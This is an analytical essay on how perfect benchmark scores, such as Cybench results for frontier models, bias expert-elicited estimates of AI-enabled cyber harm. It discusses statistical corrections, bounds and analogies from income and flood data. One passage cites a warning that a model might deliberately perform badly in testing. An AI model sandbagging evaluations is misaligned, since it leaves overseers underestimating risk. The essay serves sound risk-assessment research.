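The error then grows as the network multiplies the factors together. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a new model gives attackers a 75% chance of success at each one. The risk model uses estimates for a weaker model, which are 20% too low, so it has 60% for each step. The true probability of success is 0.75⁵, or about 24%, and the estimate is 0.60⁵, or about 8%. The ratio doesn't depend on the starting values:

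0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

Five underestimates of 20% each have reduced the estimate to about a third of its true value. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack are also 20% too low, estimated damage falls to 0.8⁸, or about a sixth, of the true value.

Ordinary errors tend to distort the result less than errors from censoring do. If each of the five estimates were equally likely to be too low or too high by the same ratio, the errors would mostly cancel, and in five cases out of eight the product would be off by no more than 25%. Errors from censoring don't cancel because every factor depends on the same outdated score, so the factors that rise with capability are all too low. Adding up several scenarios doesn't help either, since all of them use the same two benchmarks.

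In their paper on method, Murray and colleagues warn that if testers fail to bring out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately performs badly, its scores will be too low and all the risk models will underestimate the risk together. They expect this possibility, once included, to outweigh every other source of uncertainty. A saturated benchmark has the same effect even when the testers do their work perfectly.

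The compounding is limited because a probability cannot exceed 100%. If the estimate for a step is already 90%, it can be at most 10 percentage points too low. The largest errors are therefore likely in steps that the experts still considered difficult and in quantities without a maximum. The experts also disagreed most about these.

### Fabien Roger's objection

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, has questioned whether this kind of risk model is worth building and doubts that benchmark scores are very informative about the potential impact of Mythos Preview. The alternative would be to show experts the model, tell them everything testers know about what it can do, and ask how much damage they expect in a year. A benchmark's ceiling would not limit their answers, because the question is about a particular model.

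Roger also thinks that multiplying separate estimates misses the most important effects. If an attack becomes very profitable, many more people will attempt it. If losses grow, companies will spend more on defence and governments may intervene. An expert can account for these reactions when estimating total damage, but not when estimating the success of a single step.

SaferAI's researchers regard their reliance on two cybersecurity benchmarks as probably the main limitation of their approach. Some of their experts had complained that a benchmark task had little to do with the attack step in question. The researchers are working on adding other evidence, such as results from simulated company networks and records of real incidents.

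The researchers still defend the narrow questions. Experts told them that narrow questions are easier to think about, and that with a broad question, each person imagines a different scenario. Splitting up the risk also shows where it comes from, so defenders can decide which steps to protect. The researchers acknowledge that combining the answers may lose whatever accuracy the narrow questions gain. Roger replies that if experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they disagree about how to combine the steps, and using a formula chosen by the organisers hides that disagreement.

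The exchange concerns how much to tell the experts about the AI model and, separately, how finely to divide the attack. Censoring affects only what the experts know. SaferAI could keep all its narrow questions and attach a full description of Mythos Preview to each one. Roger expects even this to do worse than a direct question about total damage, but nobody has compared the two methods on AI risk. SaferAI hopes to do so.

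Roger has the stronger case on the information itself, because it is hard to justify an estimate for Mythos Preview that ignores its success at exploiting Firefox. However, the answers would then apply to only one AI model. SaferAI's human study of a single scenario took eight weeks and cost about $10,000, and Cybench scores went from 60% to 100% in about five months. Repeating the study for each important release would be expensive, but the cost is small compared with the damage that the risk models are meant to estimate.

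### Questions about real-world ability

Researchers can also leave the benchmark out and describe what people could do with the AI. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, does this for worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer by themselves. It looks at worms that destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017, and concludes that the main obstacle to building one is obtaining an "elite exploit", which takes control of widely used software remotely, gains high privileges and spreads without anyone having to click on anything.

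In a small pilot survey, cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters considered a world in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop such exploits. Their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total annual damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

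This question can't be saturated the way a benchmark can, because if AI improves further, researchers can ask about half of moderately skilled attackers, or about people with no skill. The condition is also much closer to the harm, so the experts don't have to guess how puzzle-solving carries over to crime, which the pilot's two groups disagreed about.

But it is hard to test whether a given AI model meets the condition. Leaderboards don't show what share of moderately skilled attackers can develop an elite exploit with a model's help. Measuring that would require a study with human participants, involving a skill that few people have and nobody wants to spread. GovAI recommends that AI companies test for this capability. Until they do, its survey shows how bad the consequences would be, but not whether any existing model would cause them.

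In a 2025 study of biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and skilled forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be if AI matched a team of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3% without this condition and 1.5% with it. Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

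Comparing AI with experts gives the number a clear practical meaning, since most people have some idea of what a team of virologists can do. But it's still unclear whether the question covers stronger models. "Matches experts" could mean about as good as experts or at least as good, and on the second reading a model that far exceeds them also meets the condition. The same is true of GovAI's "a quarter of attackers" if respondents take it to mean a quarter or more. Real-world ability has no maximum score, but any single level that researchers choose for a question will eventually be too low.

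### A wording without the ambiguity

To remove the ambiguity, the question has to name a harder task that the model fails, and for Cybench the Firefox test can fill that role. An organiser could use Opus 4.6, which rarely succeeded at it, as a pattern for a model near the ceiling:

> An AI model solves every Cybench task in at least 90% of single attempts. It turns known Firefox vulnerabilities into working exploits in at most 1% of attempts. Ten experienced criminals have unrestricted use of the model for three months. They have already broken into the network of a company with 200 employees, whose defences are typical of January 2026 and do not improve. How likely are they to encrypt the company's data?

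The opening sentence sets the lower limit on capability and specifies how reliable the model has to be. The sentence about Firefox sets the upper limit, so nobody has to invent one. The remaining details cover the attackers' time, their skill and the state of the defences, all of which the pilot's participants had to ask about. The question is longer than SaferAI's, but the experts read the background only once and can apply it to every step of the attack.

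To get an at-least estimate, the organiser would replace the sentence about Firefox with one that defines a reference population: "The model is a random choice from all publicly available models that met this standard on 1 December 2026, with each model counted once." The experts should also see a list of those models, because otherwise each expert will average over a different set. To get an estimate for one model, the organiser would replace the whole description of its abilities with its name and full test results.

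SaferAI could also use the Firefox test to add a value above the current top of its network. The experts would answer the same question about a model that often succeeds at the test. The ransomware scenario has ten risk factors, so each expert would give ten more answers per round, on top of the existing 50. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would then get separate estimates, and an analyst who was unsure where a new model belonged could move probability to a higher value as well as a lower one.

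## Correcting top-coded scores by assuming what lies above the ceiling

Asking experts new questions takes weeks. An analyst who has only the old estimates and a perfect score can instead assume how far above the ceiling such models tend to be, and correct the harm estimate accordingly. Economists and engineers have long treated censored data this way, and have sometimes been able to compare the results with the true values later.

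### Tobin's model

The best-known correction comes from the economist James Tobin, who in 1958 studied household spending on durable goods. Amemiya, in *Tobit Models*, describes Tobin's regression as the first in economics to allow for the fact that such spending can't be negative. Economists later called it the Tobit model. For a measurement that stops at a ceiling c, it assumes that the true value y* depends on some predictor x along a straight line, with bell-shaped errors:

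y* = a + bx + e, where e has a standard deviation of σ.

The analyst looks for the values of a, b and σ that make the data most probable. An observation below the ceiling contributes a density, the height of the bell curve at the observed value. An observation at the ceiling contributes the probability of any value from c upward:

(1/σ) × φ((y − a − bx)/σ) if y < c

1 − Φ((c − a − bx)/σ) if y = c

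Here φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(z) is the share of its area to the left of z. Suppose the ceiling c is 100 and σ is 10. If the line predicts 90 for a case at the ceiling, that observation has a probability of 16%. If it predicts 110, the probability is 84%. The Tobit model therefore does not penalize the line for passing above the ceiling, whereas ordinary regression would count the extra 10 as an error.

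Ignoring the limit usually makes the effect of x look too small. *Limited Dependent Variables* has an example with 2,798 married women, 46% of whom had paid work. Ordinary regression put the effect of having small children at 353 fewer hours of work a year, and the Tobit model put the effect on the underlying variable at 824 fewer. Dividing the ordinary estimate by the share of cases away from the limit often roughly gives the Tobit estimate, and in this example 353 divided by 0.46 is 767.

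The Tobit model is well suited to predicting Cybench scores. The four Claude models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 17.5% and 60%. A straight line fitted to the log-odds of those scores against release date predicts 67% for Opus 4.6 and 72% for Mythos Preview. Both scored 100%. The line is rough because the four scores come from different testers, but it is clearly too low, and an analyst who left out the perfect scores would not see this. A Tobit fit would include both models' scores as "at least c" and give a steeper line.

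In a risk model, however, the score is the predictor and harm is the outcome. Tobin's formula corrects a censored outcome, so it doesn't apply here, and ignoring the ceiling causes different errors.

### When the score is the predictor

Suppose five models have capabilities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and criminals cause 10 incidents a year with the weakest, 20 with the next, and so on up to 50. The benchmark's ceiling is 3, so the recorded capabilities are 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3. Regressing incidents on recorded capability gives a slope of 15.6 incidents per unit, although the true slope is 10. The estimate is too high because the three top scorers, which average 40 incidents, have an average capability of 4 but are all recorded as 3.

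Rigobon and Stoker (2003), in *Censored Regressors and Expansion Bias*, prove that with a single predictor this always happens. If β is the true slope, xᶜ the recorded predictor and x⁺ the part that the ceiling cuts off, then in large samples the estimated slope approaches

β × (1 + Λ), where Λ = Cov(x⁺, xᶜ) / Var(xᶜ).

Λ is positive because only cases with the highest recorded value have anything cut off. In the example, Λ is 0.56. Rigobon and Stoker also simulated data with a second, uncensored predictor and varied its correlation with the censored one.

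| Share of cases at the ceiling | Error in the censored predictor's effect, no correlation | Same, correlation of 0.5 | Same, correlation of 0.9 | Error in the other predictor's effect, correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.8% | +0.7% | −0.4% | +0.4% |
| 20% | +14.5% | +12.7% | −10.3% | +7.7% |
| 40% | +32.2% | +27.2% | −21.4% | +14.5% |
| 60% | +65.9% | +54.2% | −25.6% | +19.9% |

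When the correlation is high, the estimate for the uncensored predictor includes part of the censored predictor's effect. Among models with perfect scores, those trained with more computing power are probably more capable, so training compute would seem to cause harm even if it mattered only through capability. Austin and Brunner (2003) studied this kind of error in *Type I Error Inflation in the Presence of a Ceiling Effect* by testing a variable that had no effect on the outcome while controlling for another variable that had a ceiling. A test at the 5% level should give a false positive one time in twenty, but in large samples they found false positives nearly every time.

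The bias behind such a false alarm can be small. In the simulations of *Estimating linear regression models in the presence of a censored independent variable* (2004), ordinary regression greatly distorted the effect of the variable with the ceiling but only slightly distorted the effect of the other. But the margin of error shrinks as data accumulate and the bias doesn't, so with enough data even a small bias causes a false alarm. Austin and Brunner considered statistical remedies but concluded that the best solution is a scale without a ceiling.

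The earlier finding that a top-coded score makes the harm estimate too low applies to harm curves elicited from experts, whereas this literature deals with curves fitted to top-coded records. A fitted curve already allows for the stronger models in those records. In the five-model example, the fitted line predicts 39 incidents for a top score, close to the true average of 40 for the three top scorers. A curve elicited from experts who imagined a model exactly at the ceiling c gives only 30. SaferAI's curves are elicited, so we should expect an underestimate. If someone later fits a harm curve to real incidents, raising it to correct for censoring would count the stronger models twice.

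### Leaving out the top scorers

If the analyst deletes the three top scorers, the remaining two models give a slope of exactly 10. Rigobon and Stoker point out that deletion removes the bias when the predictor is censored, but not when the outcome is. Deleting the most capable models doesn't change how harm depends on capability among the rest, but deleting the most harmful ones would, because it removes models that did unusually high harm for their capability and keeps those that did unusually little.

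Ashner and Garcia (2023), in *Exploring the validity of the complete case analysis for regression models*, compare five conditions used to justify deletion and show that the stricter ones all imply the weakest. The weakest condition is that, among cases with the same predictors, those at the limit don't have systematically higher or lower outcomes than the others. Ashner and Garcia warn that the data can hardly confirm this, because it depends on unobserved values. A fixed ceiling comes close to meeting the condition, since capability largely determines which models reach it. The condition could still fail if careful developers both tested their models more thoroughly, which raises scores, and fitted better safeguards, which reduce harm.

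Deleting the top-coded scores leaves no evidence about models above the ceiling, so someone worried about Mythos Preview would lose the data on that model. The slope of 10 comes from the models at 1 and 2, and using it for the model at 5 assumes that the line stays straight.

Many analysts try to keep the censored cases by adding a yes-or-no variable that marks whether a case is at the limit. According to *Estimation with Censored Regressors* (Rigobon and Stoker, 2007), this neither corrects the bias nor improves the estimate. The paper also shows that censored cases generally contain no information about the slope unless the analyst assumes a shape for the distribution beyond the limit. *Set identification and sensitivity analysis with Tobin regressors* (Chernozhukov, Rigobon and Stoker, 2010) covers a more complicated setting with a censored predictor and could narrow the true effect only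 to a set of values. This kind of result doesn't require an assumption about the distribution beyond the limit.

With an assumed shape, the censored cases become usable. Vazquez, Ashner and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing the Parallels and Differences Between Right-Censored and Missing Covariates*, study how symptoms of Huntington disease worsen in the years before diagnosis. Some patients leave the study undiagnosed, so their time to diagnosis is right-censored. In the likelihood, such a patient contributes an average over every possible time x beyond the last visit c:

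∫ f(y | x) f(x) dx, from c upward.

Here y is the severity of the symptoms, f(y | x) is how probable that severity is at a given time before diagnosis, and f(x) is how common each time is. Severe symptoms make a short remaining time before diagnosis more plausible, so the outcome helps to estimate the unseen value.

Patients leave medical studies at different times, so if one leaves after five years, others who stay for ten can still show how common diagnoses between five and ten years are. A fixed benchmark ceiling stops every model at the same point, so the scores give no information about the shape of f beyond it. Another method that Vazquez and colleagues compare weights each fully observed patient by one divided by the probability of observing such a patient in full. That probability is zero for a model above a fixed ceiling, so the method cannot correct for the missing scores.

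### Filling in the missing capability

To correct an elicited harm estimate, the analyst replaces the top score with a distribution of capability above c and averages the harm curve over it, which gives the at-least reading. For a single named model, the distribution comes from the analyst's prior. In both cases, the analyst has to supply the distribution and the harm curve above c, and nobody has measured either.

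The average of the values above the limit depends heavily on the assumed distribution. For a standard normal distribution, the average above a limit L is φ(L) / (1 − Φ(L)), where φ is the density and Φ is the cumulative distribution function. Incomes and city sizes are often closer to a Pareto distribution, in which the share of cases above x is proportional to 1/x^α. The average above L is then L × α/(α − 1), if α is greater than 1.

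| Assumed distribution | Limit | Average above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bell curve | 1 | 1.53 |
| Standard bell curve | 2 | 2.37 |
| Pareto, exponent 3 | L | 1.5 × L |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | L | 2 × L |
| Pareto, exponent 1.5 | L | 3 × L |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average excess over the ceiling falls from 0.53 to 0.37 standard deviations as the ceiling rises from 1 to 2 standard deviations above the mean. If they follow a Pareto distribution, the average excess grows in proportion to the ceiling when the exponent is above 1, and is infinite otherwise.

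The average capability of top scorers isn't enough to estimate their average probability of harm, though, unless that probability rises linearly with capability. Suppose the probability of harm is 5% at the ceiling, and the share of top scorers more than t logits above the ceiling is e^(−t/m), so that the average excess is m. The table shows the average probability of harm if the probability stays flat above the ceiling, rises by 5 percentage points per logit, or jumps to 30% at 2.5 logits above the ceiling.

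| Average excess m | Flat curve | Steady rise | Jump to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 logits | 5% | 7.5% | 5.2% |
| 1 logit | 5% | 10% | 7.1% |
| 2 logits | 5% | 15% | 12.2% |

All nine results are compatible with the same perfect score and the same expert estimate at the ceiling. An analyst who used the average capability, c + m, instead of the whole distribution would get the right answer for the steady rise, but for the jump would get 5% in every row, because the average capability is always below the level at which the danger begins.

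The spread matters even more in a risk model that multiplies the probabilities of several steps. Suppose an attack has five steps. Half of the top-scoring models give attackers a 60% chance of success at each step, and the other half give them 90%. The whole attack then succeeds 8% of the time (0.6⁵) with the weaker models and 59% of the time (0.9⁵) with the stronger ones, for an average of 33%. If the analyst averages each step first, every step gets 75%, and the whole attack gets only 24% (0.75⁵). In a simulation like SaferAI's, the analyst should therefore draw one capability per run and use it for every step. Drawing a new capability for each step would give 24% again, because it would mix weak and strong models within a single attack.

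Statisticians call this filling-in imputation, and some distrust it for censored predictors. *SurvRegCensCov* (2014), a paper on software for such data, cites a warning by Arunajadai and Rauh that simple versions can give hugely biased estimates. They advised against imputation in general, because nobody has identified conditions that guarantee good results. That advice seems too strict when there is no better alternative, but it is a reason to try several distributions and report all the results.

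### How the corrections fared on incomes

Top-coded incomes are a good test of imputation because the US Census Bureau kept internal records with much higher limits. In *Measuring Labor Earnings Inequality using Public-Use March Current Population Survey Data*, Burkhauser, Feng and Larrimore (2008) used these records to test five ways of filling in the public data. For each, they compared inequality, measured as the variance of log earnings, with the figure from the internal records.

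| What they entered for top-coded earnings | Inequality compared with the internal records |
|---|---|
| The limit itself | Too low in every year but one |
| 1.4 times the limit | About right before 1994, far too low afterwards |
| The true average above the limit | Closer, but still too low |
| Random draws from a Pareto distribution with the true average | Far too high |
| Random draws from a Stoppa distribution with the true average and variance | Very close |

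The exception for using the limit itself was 1985, when the public and internal limits were the same. Using the true average fell short because it gives everyone above the limit the same earnings. The Pareto distribution has only one parameter, so matching the average also fixes the spread. That spread was too wide, and in many years the Pareto did worse than giving everyone the average. The Stoppa distribution adds a second parameter to the Pareto, so Burkhauser and colleagues could match both the average and the variance.

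Economists without access to the internal records had chosen their own multiples. Juhn, Murphy and Pierce used 1.33, Lemieux 1.4, and Autor, Katz and Kearney 1.5. If the tail were a Pareto distribution, these multiples would correspond to exponents of about 4, 3.5 and 3. After 1994, matching the internal records required a multiple of about 2, which would correspond to an exponent of about 2.

The change in 1994 came mainly from the Census Bureau raising the limits in its internal records, which had also been top-coded, and had little to do with the economy. The multiple of 1.4 had probably looked accurate partly because the figures used to check it were also too low. Burkhauser, Feng and colleagues, in *Estimating Trends in US Income Inequality Using the Current Population Survey*, treated even the internal records as censored and filled in their highest values from a further assumed distribution.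 An analyst could easily make a similar mistake with AI by checking a correction for Cybench against a harder benchmark on which the best models also score near the maximum.

Pareto tails can work when better data determine the exponent. Armour, Burkhauser and Larrimore (2016), in *Using the Pareto Distribution to Improve Estimates of Topcoded Earnings*, fitted them to internal records with less censoring, and the resulting trends since 1963 largely matched those other researchers had found in social security records. They also concluded that earlier methods had systematically understated top earnings. The successful corrections all relied on real incomes from above the public limit, and Cybench has no equivalent data from above its ceiling.

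Asking experts to estimate the scores above the ceiling introduces its own bias. *Biased Judgment in Censored Environments* reports four studies in which people saw data that stopped at a limit, in tasks such as estimating demand for a product. Participants relied too heavily on the values they could see, and more so when more of the data were censored or the true values varied more. Experts who have seen many models score 100% may therefore underestimate how much the models differ.

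### Floods known only to have passed a mark

Hydrologists routinely work with floods known only to have exceeded some level. US federal agencies estimate flood frequency using guidelines called Bulletin 17C. Gauges provide an exact peak flow for recent years, but for earlier years the only evidence may be a newspaper report or a mark on a building showing that the river rose above a certain height. Bulletin 17C allows engineers to enter such a flood as a range that starts at the corresponding flow and has no upper end. They enter a year without a report as a range below that flow if they have good reason to think someone would have recorded a larger flood.

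Suppose a river has 50 years of gauge readings, and in the 100 years before those readings began, it overflowed a certain bridge three times. That earlier record suggests a flood this high in about 3% of years. With only the 50 years of readings, engineers might have seen no such flood, or three by bad luck.

The engineers then fit one distribution, the log-Pearson type III, to all 150 years using the Expected Moments Algorithm. The algorithm starts from a trial distribution, calculates what floods within each range would contribute on average to the mean, spread and skew, and adjusts the distribution to match. It repeats this until the distribution stops changing. Like the Tobit model, it uses censored floods without needing their exact sizes.

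A similar calculation could use perfect scores. If three of the last ten models solved every Cybench task, about 30% of such models are at or above the ceiling. But the old floods are useful mainly because engineers also have other information. The gauge may have measured some floods that rose above the bridge. The skew, which largely determines how extreme the rarest floods are, is hard to estimate from one river, so engineers combine the river's skew with an estimate from other rivers in the region. They also assume that the same distribution applies to all 150 years, unless they have evidence of a change such as a new dam.

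AI researchers could borrow information from other benchmarks, as engineers borrow the regional skew. Models reached the top of several benchmarks before Cybench, and for some of those benchmarks testers later ran the same models on harder tasks. Researchers could base the assumed distribution on how far the first perfect scorers turned out to be above the old ceilings, which would be better than guessing. The distribution would still be uncertain, since progress in hacking may not resemble progress in a field like school mathematics.

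### Capability has no natural unit

Dollars and cubic metres of water per second mean the same thing above a measurement limit as below it, but capability has no such unit. Logits are tied to models' success rates on particular tasks, and there are no success rates above the hardest task. An analyst could just as well measure capability by the odds of solving a standard task, or by the length of task a model can complete.

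The choice of scale affects the shape of the distribution, and therefore which model above the ceiling counts as average. Suppose models exceed the ceiling by an average of 0.5 logits, with the exponential tail used earlier. The same models' odds of success on a standard task then follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, and their average odds are twice the odds at the ceiling. A model at the average number of logits has only 1.65 times the odds at the ceiling. If the average excess is 1 logit, the average odds are infinite, even though the average in logits is finite.

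Converting both the distribution and the harm curve from logits to odds doesn't change average harm, because each model keeps its own probability of harm. But the choice of scale can affect the estimate when there are no data above the ceiling and the analyst assumes a simple shape, such as a bell curve or a straight line, because a shape that is simple on one scale usually isn't simple on another.

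The choice of time scale can change an extrapolated estimate considerably. In SaferAI's pilot, the experts' average estimate was 27% for a model whose hardest task took the fastest human team 7 minutes, and 58% for one whose hardest task took 5 hours and 30 minutes. If an analyst extended a straight line through these two points to a task of 11 hours, it would reach 90% on an axis showing hours, but 64% on an axis showing doublings of time, because 11 hours is only one doubling further.

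The experts' estimates for the three tasks in between fit the line in hours better. But that line reaches 100% at just under 13 hours, and the hardest Cybench task took nearly 25, so it has to bend somewhere above the last estimate. The pilot doesn't show where. The better fit also isn't strong evidence for hours, because there were only five experts, in two groups that disagreed.

Time horizons, such as those AISI measures, are the closest thing to a natural unit. An hour of expert work means roughly the same for easy and hard tasks, and testers can in principle write longer tasks. This makes the distribution easier to discuss, because people can say whether they expect models to manage 20-hour or 200-hour tasks. But time horizons don't provide the harm curve. A criminal may gain a lot from a model that can work for 20 hours instead of 10, or nothing if the attack takes only five.

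### A moving population and few recorded harms

Even a correct distribution soon goes out of date. Suppose the capabilities of new models form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 logit and a centre that rises over time. The table shows how this rise changes the group of models that reach a sharp ceiling.

| Centre of the bell curve | Share of new models at the ceiling | Their average excess over it |
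|---|---|---|
| 2 logits below the ceiling | 2% | 0.37 logits |
| 1 logit below | 16% | 0.53 logits |
| At the ceiling | 50% | 0.80 logits |
| 1 logit above | 84% | 1.29 logits |
| 2 logits above | 98% | 2.06 logits |

An analyst who worked out the correction when 16% of new models got the top score would add 0.53 logits. When 84% get it, the correction should be more than twice as large. Evidence for updating the correction also becomes scarce, because the analyst uses scores below the ceiling to locate the bell curve, and in the last row only one new model in fifty has such a score.

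The centre can move with the release date, as in the Tobit fit to Cybench scores. The analyst then assumes a stable trend instead of a stable population. That assumption is better but still risky, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend AISI had estimated only months earlier. One unexpectedly large jump would make the correction too small for the models that matter most.

The statistical methods for censored predictors also require recorded outcomes. Vazquez and colleagues have symptom scores for every patient, including those whose diagnosis date they don't know. The corresponding records for AI would list cyberattacks and the model used in each. If attackers using one model with a perfect score succeeded far more often than attackers using another, under similar conditions, the analyst could infer that the first model was more capable and begin to estimate the harm curve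 above c. Such records hardly exist. Phishing and fraud are common enough for researchers to collect cases, but victims rarely know which model the criminals used. For the rarest and most damaging attacks, there would be enough cases to fit a curve only after the harm that the estimate is meant to help prevent had occurred.

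## Bounds and decision rules when nothing is known above the ceiling

Tail models require a distribution of capability above the ceiling, which nobody has measured. An analyst who would rather not guess can report the full range of answers consistent with the evidence.

Economists call this approach partial identification. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls a quantity partially identified when the data and assumptions confine it to a set of values that is smaller than the logical range but larger than a single point. The simplest case is a survey with missing answers. Suppose 80% of people answer a question and half of them say yes. The others might all have said no, or all yes:

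0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 40%

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 60%

The true share is therefore between 40% and 60%. A survey ten times as large would give the same range if a fifth of the people still didn't answer. Manski distinguishes this problem from statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows. Running Cybench more times, like enlarging the survey, reduces imprecision but doesn't show what a model can do above the benchmark's ceiling.

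Many researchers get a single number by assuming the people who didn't answer resemble those who did, which here gives 50%. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. For AI models, it would mean that models above the ceiling are about as harmful as those below it, which hardly anyone believes.

With no assumptions at all, the probability of harm from a model with a perfect score is between 0 and 1. If harm never falls as capability rises, and the experts were right about a model exactly at the ceiling, it is between h(c) and 1. *Manski Bounds*, a set of teaching notes, gives the general form of the first assumption, which economists call monotone treatment response. For every company j,

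θ₂ ≥ θ₁ implies hⱼ(θ₂) ≥ hⱼ(θ₁).

The curves can differ between organizations as long as none of them falls. A bank and a village school may differ widely in how much their safety changes as models improve, but the average of their curves still can't drop below its value at the ceiling.

The range doesn't show which values inside it are more likely, so the midpoint of "5% to 100%" is not a best guess. The lower end is also only as reliable as the experts' estimates. In SaferAI's pilot, the two groups' averages for the hardest task were 38% and 72%, and an analyst who doesn't want to choose between the groups should start the range at 38%.

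### A range for the number of successful attacks

Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year at an attack with two steps. With a model at the ceiling, the first step succeeds with probability 0.4, and the second succeeds with probability 0.5 once the first has worked. If a stronger model does at least as well at both steps, the number of successful attacks a year is on average between

100 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 and 100 × 1 × 1 = 100.

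The 0.5 must be the success rate among attacks that passed the first step. If the experts had instead estimated the second step's success rate across all attacks, the 40 attacks that pass the first step and the 50 that could pass the second might not overlap, so the lower limit would be zero. Manski traces the general rule for combining separate probabilities to Fréchet, who formalised an idea of the logician George Boole.

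The width of the range depends on the harm in question. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds in a year is at least 1 − 0.8¹⁰⁰, which is practically 1. But the range for the expected number of successes still spans a factor of five.

The expected financial loss has no upper bound, because the damage per success has no natural maximum. If each success costs at least $50,000, the expected loss is at least $1 million a year. The number of attempts has no natural maximum either, so the limit of 100 would no longer hold if a model let criminals attack more often.

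### What further assumptions cost

Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" states that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. In the example, each of these assumptions narrows the range when an analyst adds it to the two lower limits:

| Added assumption | Successes a year | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 to 100 | The lower limits themselves could be wrong |
| The second step can't work against the 40% of targets that keep offline backups | 20 to 60 | Attackers use AI to find targets without backups |
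| Each step's probability rises by at most 0.1 per doubling of the longest task a model can do, and the model is at most two doublings above the ceiling | 20 to 42 | Harm jumps at some level, or the model is further ahead |
| Each probability rises by exactly 0.1 per doubling, and the model is exactly one doubling above | 30 | Almost any departure from the assumption |

The backup assumption is a cap set by something AI doesn't affect. Such caps are often the easiest to defend, because people can check them without knowing anything about the model. SaferAI's experts mentioned one when they said ransom payments depend on what a victim can afford. If no victim could lose more than $2 million, the expected loss in the example would be between $1 million and $200 million a year. But a stronger model may lead attackers to richer victims, and then the cap would be based on the wrong group of companies.

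To bound the probability of harm by limiting how fast it can rise, we need to know that limit and how far above the ceiling the model is. Elicited estimates can suggest the limit. In the pilot, the average estimate rose from 48% to 58% between the last two tasks, which took the fastest human teams about 4 hours and 5.5 hours. That is about 23 percentage points per doubling of task time. If the probability rises no faster than this, it is between 58% and 81% for a model that can manage tasks of up to 11 hours. At about 20 hours the upper limit is back at 100%, and the hardest Cybench task took nearly 25 hours. The assumption therefore helps only for models close to the pilot's hardest task, and a perfect score is no evidence that a model is that close.

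The last row of the table gives a single number because it assumes a straight line. *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* examines a similar assumption that many economists make, that the response is a straight line with the same slope for everyone, but calls it "rarely credible" and doesn't endorse its use.

Manski argues that such assumptions are popular because both scientists and the public reward definite answers. He calls this temptation "the lure of incredible certitude". There is also a respectable case for making these assumptions. The statistician William Cochran, who helped to propose a worst-case analysis of missing survey answers in 1954, later concluded that the resulting figures were too large to be useful. Whether a range of 20 to 100 attacks is too wide to be useful depends on the decision.

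### Comparing the range with a tolerated risk

Let L be the lower end of the range, U the upper end, and T the highest risk that the decision-maker will tolerate.

- If L > T, the risk is too high, whatever lies above the ceiling.
- If U ≤ T, the risk is acceptable.
- If L ≤ T < U, the evidence doesn't settle the question.

If a regulator tolerates 10 successful attacks a year, the lower limit of 20 is enough to show that the risk is too high, and nobody has to find out how much stronger the model is. If the regulator tolerates 50, the range of 20 to 100 is too wide to show whether the risk is acceptable. Someone who accepts the limit on steepness gets a range of 20 to 42 and can call the risk acceptable, but that conclusion depends on the assumption. Without further assumptions, the upper limit U is always the maximum, so a perfect score can show that a risk is too high but not that it is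 low enough.

In practice, T may apply to the uplift instead of the total. The pilot's experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI. For the hardest task, Group A's estimate was 47 percentage points above that baseline and Group B's was 13 points above it. If a developer tolerates an increase of at most 10 points, both estimates exceed the limit, but at a limit of 20 points, only Group A's does.

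### The 2011 Tohoku earthquake

Japan's tsunami forecasters treated a saturated reading as exact when an earthquake struck off the north-east coast on 11 March 2011. According to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013), the agency issues its first warning about three minutes after an earthquake, so it relies on a quick magnitude scale that uses seismic waves with periods of up to about five seconds. Above a magnitude of about 8, these waves barely grow as earthquakes get larger. The scale gave 7.9, and the agency used the closest match in a database of simulated tsunamis to forecast waves of 6 metres in Miyagi and 3 metres in Iwate and Fukushima.

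The true magnitude was 9.0, which meant about 45 times as much energy as first estimated. The first estimate had seemed plausible because earlier research had led the agency to expect an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that region. A slower and more accurate method should have corrected it within 15 minutes, but the shaking had also pushed most of the broadband seismometers in Japan past their limit. The correction came instead from a buoy about 10 kilometres offshore, which recorded a sudden rise in sea level at around 15:10. Four minutes later the agency raised its forecast to over 10 metres for Miyagi and to 6 metres for Iwate and Fukushima. At 15:30 it raised the forecast for those two to over 10 metres as well.

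Around 20,000 people died or went missing. The agency thinks the low forecasts may have led some people to believe the seawalls would hold and may have delayed their evacuation. Some of the wave measurements were also censored. The tsunami damaged the gauge at Ofunato, so the record there is "8.0 meters or higher", and surveyors later found traces of waves up to 16 meters high.

The agency changed its rule in March 2013. It still issues a warning within about three minutes, but first checks for signs that its quick magnitude estimate is too low, such as strong long-period waves or an unusually large area of violent shaking. If it finds them, it bases the warning on the largest fault expected in the area or on a maximum magnitude set in advance, and describes the coming wave as "Huge" without giving a height. About 15 minutes after the earthquake, it uses better data to replace "Huge" with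 a forecast in metres. The agency prefers to start with a high estimate because a power cut could prevent a second warning from reaching people. It also installed 80 seismometers that can record a huge earthquake without saturating.

Scientific American's *Japan's Tsunami Warning System Drops Wave-Height Estimates* notes that the quick method tends to give low estimates when an earthquake lasts more than a minute, because it uses only signals from the first minute. Forecasters therefore know in advance which estimates to distrust. AI testers also know which scores to distrust, because they can see when a model has solved every task.

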